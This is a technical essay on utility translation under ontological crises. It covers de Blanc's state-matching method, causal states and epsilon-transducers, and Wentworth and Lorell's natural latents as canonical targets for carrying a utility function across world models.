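# Minimal predictive states and natural latents as canonical targets for translating utility functions

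## Why a utility function needs translating, and what a canonical state would offer

A utility function assigns a number to each way things might turn out. Decision theorists use it to describe what an agent wants, with the agent picking the action that has the highest expected utility. To compute that expectation, the agent needs a world model, a probabilistic account of how its observations arise. Most world models explain observations through latents, which are variables in the model that the agent does not observe. A thermometer reading is an observation, and the molecular motion that produces it is a latent. People care a good deal about latents. A parent who gets a cheerful phone call from a child is glad mainly because the call is evidence that the child is well.

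A utility function often takes the states of a world model as its inputs, which causes trouble when the agent replaces the model. This is usually called an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where "ontology" means roughly "world model". In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a classical physics model has the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, there may be no atoms in it for the utility function to refer to. The agent then cannot rank its options until it restates its utility function in terms of the new model's states. This restatement is called utility translation.

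A utility function can fail outright when the agent's world model changes. *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around the house until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. Its utility function takes a list of household objects as input, so the robot crashes when the new model supplies something else. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, which its utility function measures by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Given evidence for nuclear physics, it will conclude that a huge computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics for its benefit, and it will try to maximize the diamond outside the simulation. An agent that could accept nuclear physics would still have to decide whether carbon-14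 counts as carbon, a question that could not be expressed in its old model. The problem also arises without new physics. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, an agent smaller than its world needs models at several levels, with tables and chairs in the higher ones, and the levels do not match perfectly.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the utility function over the agent's percepts, which stay the same whatever the model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the environment, for which any reward signal is only a proxy. He wants to keep the utility function defined over the model's states, even as those states change.

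### De Blanc's method

De Blanc uses finite state models, whose states are hidden. At each time step, a model receives a motor symbol (the agent's action), moves to a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and outputs a sensor symbol that depends on the current state. For each action x, column j of the transition matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent does x in state j. A single output matrix A lists, in column j, the probabilities of the sensor symbols in state j. The motor and sensor alphabets belong to the agent's body, so the old model O₀ and the new model O₁ share them.

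Since U assigns values to old states, the agent needs a map φ from new states back to old ones. The new utility function is the composition U∘φ, which gives each new state the value of its corresponding old state. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so each new state maps to a probability distribution over old states, and its value is the average of U over that distribution.

Which φ, though? De Blanc asks that it depend only on the structure of the two models and ignore how anyone has labelled the states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their states preserves every transition and output probability, then φ should be such a matching, and if they are nearly isomorphic φ should nearly be one. He therefore brings in a second map from old states to new, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and tries to make each model simulate the other.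 The idea comes from bisimulation, the computer scientist's term for a relation between the states of two models under which either model can simulate the other. (A bisimulation can also relate states within a single model, and merging the states it relates leaves the model's outputs and transitions unchanged.) To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to carry its state over to the old model, take the action there and carry the result back. The best pair of maps minimises

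Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. For two distributions p and q it is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when they agree and grows as q becomes a worse approximation to p. The model's own matrix always plays the part of p. (The formula as de Blanc prints it has a surplus map in each of the two sensor terms, so that the matrices do not fit together; his text gives the form above.)

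The paper contains no argument for using this measure of distance. A reader in the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why it was chosen over others, noting that the divergence is not symmetrical. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models.

### The corridor

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and moving into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

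De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps improving them in small steps. It found several local optima, maps that no small change improves, and he reports the best result of ten runs. This is the fitted φ, with each column showing where a new cell goes:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
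| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

φ maps the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. Composing U with φ gives utility 1 at the right end of the longer corridor and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc allows that one might also, with a bit of a stretch, have the agent stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor turned out to be longer than the agent thought.

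The fit is rougher than it looks from the table. In the new model, an agent that moves left from the middle cell lands in cell 2 for certain. Through the old model, φ places the agent in old cell 3 with probability 0.496, the move takes it to old cell 2, and the fitted φ⁻¹ sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715. The agent therefore ends up in the correct cell with a probability of only about 0.355. No pair of maps can make the whole sum zero, because a four-cell corridor cannot reproduce movement along five cells.

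It is also an easy case, because the thing the agent values has its own sensor symbol. If the agent had valued the third of the four cells, the same φ would give utility 1 to the new fourth cell and 0.496 to the new middle cell. The 0.496 comes from the fit between the transition matrices, not from anyone's decision that the middle cell is half as good, and another local optimum might well give a different number.

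### What matching predictions leaves open

More computing power would deal with the local optima, at least for small models, but it would not help with ties. Suppose both models include a lamp behind the corridor wall that is permanently lit or permanently dark and that the agent will never see. The old model now has eight states and the new one ten. For any φ that pairs lit with lit, changing it (and φ⁻¹) to pair lit with dark gives exactly the same score, because swapping lit and dark leaves every transition and output matrix unchanged. If the agent wants the lamp lit, one version rewards a lit lamp and the other rewards a dark one. A neutral map that splits every state evenly between lit and dark does worse than either, because it does not preserve the lamp's state from one step to the next, which adds log 2 to every transition column. Hill-climbing would tend towards one of the two pairings,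 depending on the random starting values.

Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with an example. If someone spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two, you can rule out six oranges, but you cannot tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle that. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considered the possibility that no observation would settle the choice between theories. In his words, quoted in Bergström's *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, there are "alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways".

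Some of these alternatives differ only in their words. Quine's own example, discussed in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022), is to exchange "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The result contradicts the original as written, but it makes the same predictions, and anyone would call it the same theory in different words. An agent that knows which words were exchanged can make the same exchange in its utility function. In the lamp example, the agent can't work this out from the predictions. Quine left open whether every system of the world must also have rivals that no reinterpretation of its terms, "however devious", would reconcile with it. Johannesson partly answers this question by showing that every consistent theory that has a computable set of axioms and postulates infinitely many theoretical entities has such a rival.

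It is hard to know how much an agent should worry about Johannesson's rival theories. He builds them by renaming part of the original theory and then adding arithmetic about a new sort of number, including a sentence to the effect that the enlarged theory is consistent. The addition has no bearing on observation, and a learner with even a slight preference for simplicity would probably never adopt it, although Johannesson shows how to weave it into the other claims so that it no longer looks like an addition. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the same Quine paper but point out that concepts do tend to converge in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, and engineers can merge separately trained neural networks with some success. They say this convergence still lacks a guarantee.

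### A canonical state

One way to seek a guarantee is to stop matching the two models as they stand. Reduce each of them first to an object that is unique up to isomorphism, meaning that any two objects that meet the definition differ only in how their elements are labelled, and put the utility function on that object. There are three main candidates:

- causal states, which are classes of histories that give the same probabilities for the future
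- minimal sufficient statistics, the leanest summaries of some data that keep everything the data say about a chosen target
- natural latents, which make two or more observables independent and can be read off each of them alone

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* observes that the inputs to human values are latents in human world models, such as friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime. It proposes using natural latents to connect these to the latents in another agent's model.

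The corridor shows how a reduction would work. Suppose one agent has the four-cell model with the lamp, which has eight states, and a second agent's model has the same four cells but three possible lamp colours, which makes twelve states. The two models predict the same observations under every course of action. Merging all states of a model that give the same predictions produces a partition, a division of the states into non-overlapping classes that together include every state. The first agent gets four classes of two states and the second gets four classes of three. The classes match one to one, cell by cell, and the matching preserves every transition and output probability, so the two reduced models are isomorphic. A utility function that rewards being at the right end of the corridor can then be translated from the first agent to the second without fitting or random starts.

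Uniqueness up to isomorphism doesn't guarantee a unique translation, because an object can be isomorphic to itself in more than one way. Reflecting the corridor, so that the first cell becomes the fourth, and exchanging left and right in both the actions and the sensor symbols leaves the structure unchanged. An agent that knew the other's model only as a pattern, without knowing which of the other's symbols meant "left", would have two equally good matchings, and one of them would send it to the wrong end of the corridor. De Blanc's fixed alphabets rule out the reflection. In a model reduced by merging, shared symbols leave only one matching, since no two classes give the same predictions. The guarantee therefore depends on the shared symbols as well as the reduction.

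It also requires the two models to agree about the observations in question, and in de Blanc's own example they do not. The agent needs three moves to get from one end to the other in the four-cell model and four in the five-cell model. Their reduced forms have four and five classes, so no isomorphism connects them, and the agent must again look for an approximate fit. Wentworth and Lorell require only that the models agree about some of the observables, which is more realistic for an agent that has just found its old model to be wrong. A canonical state can then serve as a translation target only for values that depend on the part where the old and new models agree.

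The lamp is the other difficulty. Merging states by their predictions did away with the tie between lit and dark, and it did so by dropping the lamp from the model. For an agent that only wants to reach the right end this costs nothing. An agent that wants the lamp lit now has a utility function that gives different values to states in the same class, and there is no single number to write on that class. (The check for this is the factoring test.)

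A reduction can also start from the goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) takes the meaning of a goal representation to be the optimal behaviour it induces, and points to related work on which details a world model can leave out without changing that behaviour. For example, a driver who knows every bike path in town will ignore them when planning a route, since cars cannot use them. Canonical states instead leave out whatever makes no difference to prediction, regardless of what the agent wants, so two agents with different aims can arrive at the same states. But this kind of reduction does not keep a distinction merely because someone cares about it, so it may discard something people value.

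## Computing the minimal predictive states of a process

Statisticians had a way to discard information that makes no difference to prediction long before anyone applied it to an agent's world model. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and someone flips it ten times to estimate p. They only need to record the number of heads, because the order of the flips gives no further information about p. Each sequence with k heads has probability pᵏ(1−p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, so all sequences with k heads are equally likely. If three flips came up heads, there are 120 possible sequences, and each has probability 1/120 given the count, whatever the value of p.

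This makes the count a sufficient statistic. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) trace the definition to Ronald Fisher, who in 1922 required that the probabilities of the data given the summary be the same for every value of the parameter. Their paper is about simplifying the simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents. This problem has no parameter to estimate, so they use a target variable Y instead. A summary T = f(X) of data X is sufficient for Y if X and Y are independent given T. An equivalent condition uses the mutual information I(X;Y), the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. Processing the data can never increase it, so I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y), and the two are equal exactly when T is sufficient.

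The same data usually have many sufficient statistics. The full sequence of ten flips is one, and so is the pair of counts for the first five flips and the last five. The total number of heads is a function of either one, but doesn't determine them. Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé called a sufficient statistic minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic for the same target, and for the coin the total is minimal. Minimal sufficient statistics are unique up to isomorphism, because any two are functions of each other and so divide up the possible data in the same way.

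One way to construct a minimal sufficient statistic is to put two possible data sets x and x′ in the same class when p(y|x) = p(y|x′) for every value y of the target. This always works when the data have countably many possible values. Some infinite families of distributions on larger spaces have no minimal sufficient statistic, but the known examples are rather contrived, and Rosas and colleagues say only that minimal ones exist in a wide range of settings.

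### Causal states

The recipe above also applies when the data are everything a process has produced so far and the target is everything it will produce. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider processes that emit one symbol at a time from a countable alphabet, and whose statistics do not change over time. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states are the limit of a series of finer and finer groupings. The first puts histories together if they give the same probabilities for the next symbol, the second if they give the same probabilities for the next two symbols, and so on.

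The word "causal" is stronger than the definition justifies. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use it in the weakest mathematical sense available, Hume's, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. Finding a causal state therefore doesn't require intervening on the process.

An observer can track the causal state without storing the history, because the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Crutchfield and his colleagues call this property unifilarity. To see why it holds, suppose histories h and h′ are in the same state and the process emits the symbol s after each. The probability of a future f after h followed by s is P(sf|h)/P(s|h). The numerator and denominator are the same for h′ because h and h′ share a state, so the two longer histories also share a causal state. The causal states and their transition probabilities make up the process's epsilon-machine.

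Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of dividing histories into classes. They measure the cost of a division by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the classes. This is the average number of bits of memory needed to record the current class. They prove that

- no division predicts the future better than the causal states do, which makes the causal states a sufficient statistic
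- no division that predicts equally well needs less memory
- any division that predicts equally well with the same memory is identical to the causal states, apart from labels and a set of histories with total probability zero.

The last two results depend on the lemma that any rival division that predicts as well as the causal states must refine them, meaning that each of its classes lies inside a single causal state. Suppose instead that one of its classes contains histories from two causal states, each with positive probability. The prediction for that class is then a mixture of two different distributions, which always has more entropy than its components have on average. The rival therefore leaves more uncertainty about the future than the causal states do.

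The rival's class R now determines the causal state S, and a function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable, so S is minimal. For uniqueness, suppose that R and S have the same finite entropy. The uncertainty that remains about R once S is known is H(R) − H(S), which is zero, so S also determines R. The exception for histories of probability zero seems harmless, because they never occur and nothing observable depends on which class they are assigned to.

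For these theorems, Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the probabilities are known exactly, that time and symbols are discrete, and that predictions use only the process's own past. They also point out that the result applies to predicting futures of every length. Someone who only had to predict the next five symbols could merge histories whose predictions first differ at the sixth, and would need less memory.

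### A worked example

The golden mean process emits 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next symbol is a fair coin flip. After a 0 it is always 1, so two 0s never occur in a row. (The number of allowed sequences grows with each added symbol by a factor that approaches the golden ratio.)

All histories that end in 1 give the same probabilities for the future, and so do all histories that end in 0. The two groups give different probabilities for the next symbol, so the process has two causal states, A (the last symbol was 1) and B (the last symbol was 0). From A, the process either emits 1 and stays in A or emits 0 and goes to B, with probability 1/2 each. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A.

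Let a and b be the long-run probabilities of the two states. The process reaches B only from A, and only half the time, so b = a/2. Since a + b = 1, a is 2/3 and b is 1/3. The memory is the entropy of the states,

H(S) = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the state. That is one bit in A and nothing in B, which gives

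h = (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 bit per symbol.

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives 0.918 for both the memory and the entropy rate. The entropy rate should be 2/3, which is the value given by the paper's own formula and by *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*. The mistake may have come about because 0.918 is also the uncertainty about a symbol for someone who remembers no earlier symbols.

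Comparing three predictors shows the refinement lemma at work.

| What the predictor remembers | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.918 |
| The last symbol | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| The last two symbols | 1.585 | 0.667 |

The predictor with no memory merges A and B, so it predicts less accurately. The predictor with a two-symbol memory has three classes, 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/3. It predicts no better than the causal states, and each of its classes lies within one of them, with 01 and 11 in A and 10 in B.

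The last few symbols do not always determine the causal state. In what Barnett and Crutchfield call the even process, 1s always come in blocks of even length between 0s, and after an even number of 1s the next symbol is a fair coin flip. To predict it, an observer has to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, and no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell. Like the golden mean process, the even process has two causal states, with the same probabilities and the same chances of moving between them. The two machines differ only in which symbols go with which moves: a 0 keeps the machine in its more common state in the even process, while a 1 does so in the golden mean process. An agent that matched the states of two models by probabilities alone could confuse these processes, so the matching has to respect the symbols, as it did for the corridor.

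The whole past and the whole future of the golden mean process share only about 0.252 bits of mutual information, according to *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009). A perfect predictor has to store more than three times that amount. "Minimal" here means minimal for prediction, and a model that only has to generate the process may need to store less.

### Adding actions

An agent's observations also depend on its actions. Barnett and Crutchfield handle this with a channel, a collection of output processes, one for each sequence of inputs. For an agent, the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations. Rosas and colleagues call this collection the agent's interface and require that observations not depend on future actions.

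A history now lists past actions as well as past observations. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent when

p(yₜ … yₜ₊ₗ | h, aₜ … aₜ₊ₗ) = p(yₜ … yₜ₊ₗ | h′, aₜ … aₜ₊ₗ)

for every length l, every sequence of future actions a and every sequence of future observations y. The equivalence classes are the states of the epsilon-transducer. The two histories have to agree about every course of action, including those the agent would never choose. (Whether these probabilities describe actions that someone sets or actions that someone merely sees is a separate choice.)

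Reinforcement learning has much the same construction in the predictive state representation, which Littman and Sutton introduced in 2001. It represents the agent's state as a list of probabilities, each for a particular sequence of observations given a particular sequence of actions. The complete list identifies the equivalence class, and Rosas and colleagues treat the two constructions as one. Littman and Sutton, however, looked for a few probabilities from which all the others can be calculated by a linear formula. Such formulas matter for the limits of the uniqueness theorem.

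Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards. It sees only whether the top card is red or black, and it can either move that card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. A full model of the deck has 13! states, about 6.2 billion. The epsilon-transducer has to keep the order of the colours seen since the last shuffle. Once the first card returns to the top, the colours repeat in the same order, so a robot that saw red and then black has a different future from one that saw black and then red. Rosas and colleagues say that the robot needs to remember only how many cards of each colour it has seen since the last shuffle, but these counts are enough only until the first card returns.

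Even so, it has at most 16,383 states, one for each sequence of up to 13 colours. Only a card's colour affects what the robot sees, so the states omit everything else about the cards, including whether the top card is an ace, which someone might care about.

### From any predictive model to the same transducer

So far the states have been classes of histories. An agent's world model normally has states of some other kind, such as cells in a corridor or arrangements of cards, and the agent needs a way to get from those to the epsilon-transducer. Rosas and colleagues use bisimulation. They merge two states of a model only if, for every action,

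- both states give each observation the same probability
- after each observation, both states have the same probability of moving into each merged class.

(Their formal definition leaves the observation out of the second condition, but their proofs put it back. Without it one could merge a state that leads to C after a 0 and to D after a 1 with another that does the reverse, and the two have different futures whenever C and D do.)

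The largest possible world model, in a sense, is one whose state is the entire history. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the Borges character who could not forget. Merging as many of its states as bisimulation allows gives the epsilon-transducer. Their Theorem 3 extends this result to all predictive world models, meaning those whose state gives no information about future observations beyond what you could already infer from the history and the planned actions. The minimal bisimulation of any such model (the one that merges as much as possible) is isomorphic to the epsilon-transducer.

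The main step of the proof compares a state r of a predictive model with a history h that can occur with it. Given r, the history adds nothing to the prediction, because the state of such a model already contains everything in the past that is relevant to it, and given h, r adds nothing because the model is predictive. So r and h give the same predictions, and merging states with the same predictions produces the same classes as merging histories with the same predictions. This merging is a bisimulation because the class of h, the action and the observation together determine the next class, as they did for causal states.

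The corridor models with the hidden lamp are predictive if the agent knows its starting cell, since it can then work out its current cell from its moves. Theorem 3 therefore explains why the eight-state and twelve-state versions reduced to the same four classes.

To make a non-predictive model predictive, the agent replaces the hidden state with its belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Rosas and colleagues prove that these beliefs, started from the right initial probabilities, generate the same interface as the original model. Because the beliefs depend only on the past, Theorem 3 applies to them. Two agents with quite different hidden states can therefore arrive at the same transducer if they agree about what they would observe under every course of action.

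This is the strongest uniqueness result available for an agent that acts, and it is about as much as one could ask of a translation target. But the states the procedure produces are states of knowledge. If the corridor agent starts in one of the two middle cells and does not know which, its transducer has a fifth state, meaning "cell 2 or cell 3, with equal probability". After its first move, the agent knows which cell it is in and never returns to that state. Rosas and colleagues note that a model with finitely many hidden states can have an epsilon-transducer with infinitely many, because the beliefs never settle into a finite set. The canonical transducer may then be far larger than the model it came from, and an agent could only approximate it.

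### Where uniqueness stops

Theorem 3 does not cover models whose states contain information about the future that the past does not. A simple example for the golden mean process is a model whose state is the next symbol instead of the last one. In state 0 the process emits a 0 and moves to state 1. In state 1 it emits a 1, and then a fair coin picks the next state. This model produces the same sequences with the same probabilities as the epsilon-machine. Like the epsilon-machine, it has two states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so its memory is also 0.918 bits.

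Bisimulation cannot merge these two states, because they emit different symbols. So the process has two models, each as small as bisimulation can make it, and they are not isomorphic. In the epsilon-machine, state A can emit either symbol, whereas each state of the new model can emit only one. The new model isn't predictive because its state includes the result of a coin flip that the observer has not seen yet. (Rosas and colleagues take this to its limit with a model called Sunef the prophet, which they bring in while discussing models that run backward. It draws the outcome of every possible course of action before anything happens.)

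This is an obstacle for utility translation. Suppose one agent uses the epsilon-machine, another uses the next-symbol model, and someone matches their states by probability. This pairs "the last symbol was 1" with "the next symbol is 1", and the two agents are in matching states at only one step in three. Both can still arrive at the epsilon-machine if the second agent replaces its hidden states with its beliefs about them. After a 1 it considers both states equally likely, and after a 0 it is certain of state 1. These two beliefs correspond to A and B. But the agents cannot reduce their hidden-state models separately by bisimulation and expect the results to match.

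The epsilon-transducer often isn't the smallest model of any kind, so asking for the smallest model isn't a reliable way to restore its uniqueness. For example, the corridor agent that wakes in an unknown middle cell needs five predictive states, but a model with only the four cells as states, and a coin flip to choose the starting cell, generates the same observations.

The fifth state is redundant because it is linearly dependent on the others. Each state can be described by a row of probabilities, one for every sequence of observations under every sequence of actions, and the row for "cell 2 or cell 3" is the average of the rows for cell 2 and cell 3. Bisimulation can only merge states whose rows are identical, so it does not remove the fifth state. Rosas and colleagues call the number of linearly independent rows the canonical dimension. If a model has exactly as many states as its canonical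 dimension, no model with fewer states can generate the same interface. The four-cell corridor meets this condition. However, the model is no longer predictive once the fifth state is removed, because it starts in the true cell, which the agent could not have inferred.

Here an average did the job. Sometimes the dependence involves subtraction, and then ordinary probabilities are not enough. Imagine a machine that announces a pair of digits, each 0 or 1. The agent asks for either the first digit or the second, and the machine repeats that digit and announces a new random pair. The agent has four predictive states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Their rows satisfy

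row(11) = row(10) + row(01) − row(00),

so the canonical dimension is three. But no ordinary model can manage with three states. After the machine announces 11, it must be certain to answer 1 to either question, and the other three pairs need equally definite answers of their own. Each pair requires a state that the others cannot use.

Reducing the model to three states requires negative quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 like probabilities but may fall below zero. The model then represents the pair 11 as state 10 with weight 1, state 01 with weight 1 and state 00 with weight −1. This gives the right predictions. For example, the probability that the first digit is 1 is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Rosas and colleagues show that, with quasi-probabilities, standard matrix methods can always reduce a finite model to its canonical dimension. They know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest model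 with ordinary probabilities.

They describe the drawback as a loss of interpretability, since nobody can sample a run of a model whose states have negative weights. Such a model can also lose what a utility function values. Suppose the agent values the pair 11 at 1 and the other three pairs at 0. In the three-state model, the expected utility of 11 is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, even though every prediction is still correct. The choice of states is also not unique up to relabelling. If we instead kept 11, 10 and 01 and wrote 00 as a combination of those, 11 would keep its value of 1. Minimal models of this kind are unique only up to a linear change of coordinates, so there is no particular set of states for a utility function to refer to.

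## Finding a natural latent and proving that it translates

The epsilon-transducer works as a translation target when two agents agree about everything they would observe under every course of action. Wentworth and Lorell require much less agreement. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment and give the same joint probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂. These might be two regions of space, or one region at two times. The agents may disagree about all other observables, and the setting doesn't include actions.

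Alice and Bob each use their own latents to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. If Alice stands for an agent's old model and Bob for its new one, that function is a map φ from new states to old ones. The agent can then compose its utility function with φ, as de Blanc proposed, without fitting anything.

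### Mediation and redundancy

A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once you know M:

P(x₁, x₂ | m) = P(x₁ | m) P(x₂ | m).

The bias of a die mediates between two rolls, because one roll helps you predict the other only through what it reveals about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, so each agent's latent fully explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

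A latent R is redundant if each observable on its own determines it, meaning there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. One example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which you can tell from any small patch of the bike.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. A mediator can contain unnecessary information. For example, X₁ itself is a mediator, and so is the die's bias together with an unrelated coin flip. Redundancy alone doesn't guarantee that a latent contains enough information, since a constant is always redundant. A theorem connects the two conditions by showing that any mediator determines any redundant latent.

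In the exact case the proof is short. Fix a value m of the mediator. Since X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), but these two are also equal. For any value r, therefore,

P(R = r | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = P(R = r | m)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so m settles the value of R.

A natural latent Λ is both redundant and a mediator. Every mediator determines every redundant latent, so Λ is determined by every mediator and itself determines every redundant latent. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so natural latents are unique up to isomorphism.

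Alice has her guarantee if her latent is natural, because Bob's latent mediates by assumption and therefore determines hers. She doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's latent, and it doesn't have to be natural. It may contain much extra detail, in which case φ maps many of Bob's states to one of Alice's.

Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates and every latent Bob could use determines it, then it is natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each mediates. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. The assumption that her latent mediates is necessary because every latent determines a constant. A latent that isn't natural may still translate into a particular Bob's model, but Alice would have to look at that model to find out.

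### How much error the theorem tolerates

Real latents meet the two conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the mediation error by the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know M, written I(X₁;X₂|M). They measure the redundancy errors by the uncertainty about R that remains after you see one observable, H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂). The theorem then becomes

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

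To see why, we can split the uncertainty about R given M into the part that would remain after seeing X₂ and the part that seeing X₂ would remove. The remaining part is at most H(R|X₂). X₂ can remove uncertainty about R only by providing information about X₁, which accounts for at most I(X₁;X₂|M), or about whatever is still uncertain about R once X₁ is known, which is at most H(R|X₁).

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, takes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, while the second leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the first batch's median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. If both redundancy errors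 are set to 0.058 bits, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits. Since the first redundancy error is zero, the inequality above lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, however. Even if both batches come up mostly heads, the first still helps predict whether the second will have 60% or 90% heads. The obvious candidate is the bias, but it has to be rounded because no finite batch can identify a real number exactly. Coarser rounding makes the value easier to recover from either batch but leaves more of their shared information unexplained. By a normal approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. If you sort the first batch's proportion of heads into eight equal bands, the second batch leaves about 0.35 bits of uncertainty about the band, and about 1.2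 bits of the shared information remain unexplained. With sixteen bands, these errors are about 0.7 and 0.6 bits. Longer batches share more information and support more bands, but the two errors still add up to about 1.3 bits with the best number of equal bands, so the rounded bias becomes a better natural latent only relative to the amount of shared information.

### When a natural latent exists

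We can look for an exact natural latent of two observables with finitely many values by using their joint probability table, which has a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. We link a row to a column whenever their cell is above zero, and rows and columns connected by a chain of links form a block. Anything that each observable determines on its own must stay the same along every link, so the block's label is the largest redundant latent. If X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block, the label also mediates between them and is the natural latent. Otherwise, no exact natural latent exists.

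A table with no zeros has a single block, so its only candidate is a constant, and a constant mediates only between observables that are already independent. Two single flips of the coin above match two times out of three, so they are not independent, and all four outcomes are possible, so their table has no zeros. They therefore have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that they have no good approximate one either, because a single flip gives too little information about the bias.

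Interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell describe three places where one would expect them.

- In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk of moderate size gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the molecular details of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.
- The first 500 rolls of a biased die and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and they are independent given the bias.
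- In some Markov chains (processes whose next state depends only on the current one), one part of the state almost never changes over a long period while the chain forgets the rest. The part that lasts is then a natural latent between the state at the start of the period and the state at the end. Imagine a ball in a shaken box with a high partition: after a minute the ball could be anywhere in its half of the box, but it is almost certainly in the same half.

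Such a latent is easy to spoil by making it too precise. Wentworth and Lorell warn against replacing the bias of a die with the average frequencies over all the rolls, because anyone who knows those exact frequencies and all the rolls but one can work out the last roll. Likewise, the total number of heads in both batches of coin flips is a poor mediator, because the total and the count in the first batch together determine the count in the second.

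### When the causal state is a natural latent

Every natural latent is also a minimal sufficient statistic. Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent over X₁ and X₂. Λ is a function of X₁, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ is a sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂. Any other sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂ also mediates between X₁ and X₂, so by the theorem it determines Λ, which is therefore minimal. The same argument with X₁ and X₂ swapped shows that Λ is also the minimal sufficient statistic of X₂ for X₁.

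Conversely, if the two minimal sufficient statistics determine each other, then each can be computed from either observable alone. Each also mediates between the observables, so each is a natural latent. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die similarly, as the smallest summary of the first thousand rolls that is relevant to the second thousand, and vice versa.

The two statistics usually differ, but James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2022), in *Trimming the Independent Fat*, prove that they share exactly as much information with each other as the full observables do. This gives a numerical test for a natural latent, which exists exactly when the entropy of either statistic equals I(X₁;X₂), meaning that the other observable fully determines that statistic.

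Let X₁ be the whole past of a process and X₂ its whole future. The minimal sufficient statistic of the past for the future is the causal state. The minimal sufficient statistic of the future for the past is what James and colleagues call the reverse-time causal state, a class of futures that all give the same probabilities for the past. Past and future therefore have an exact natural latent only if the causal state can also be determined from the future.

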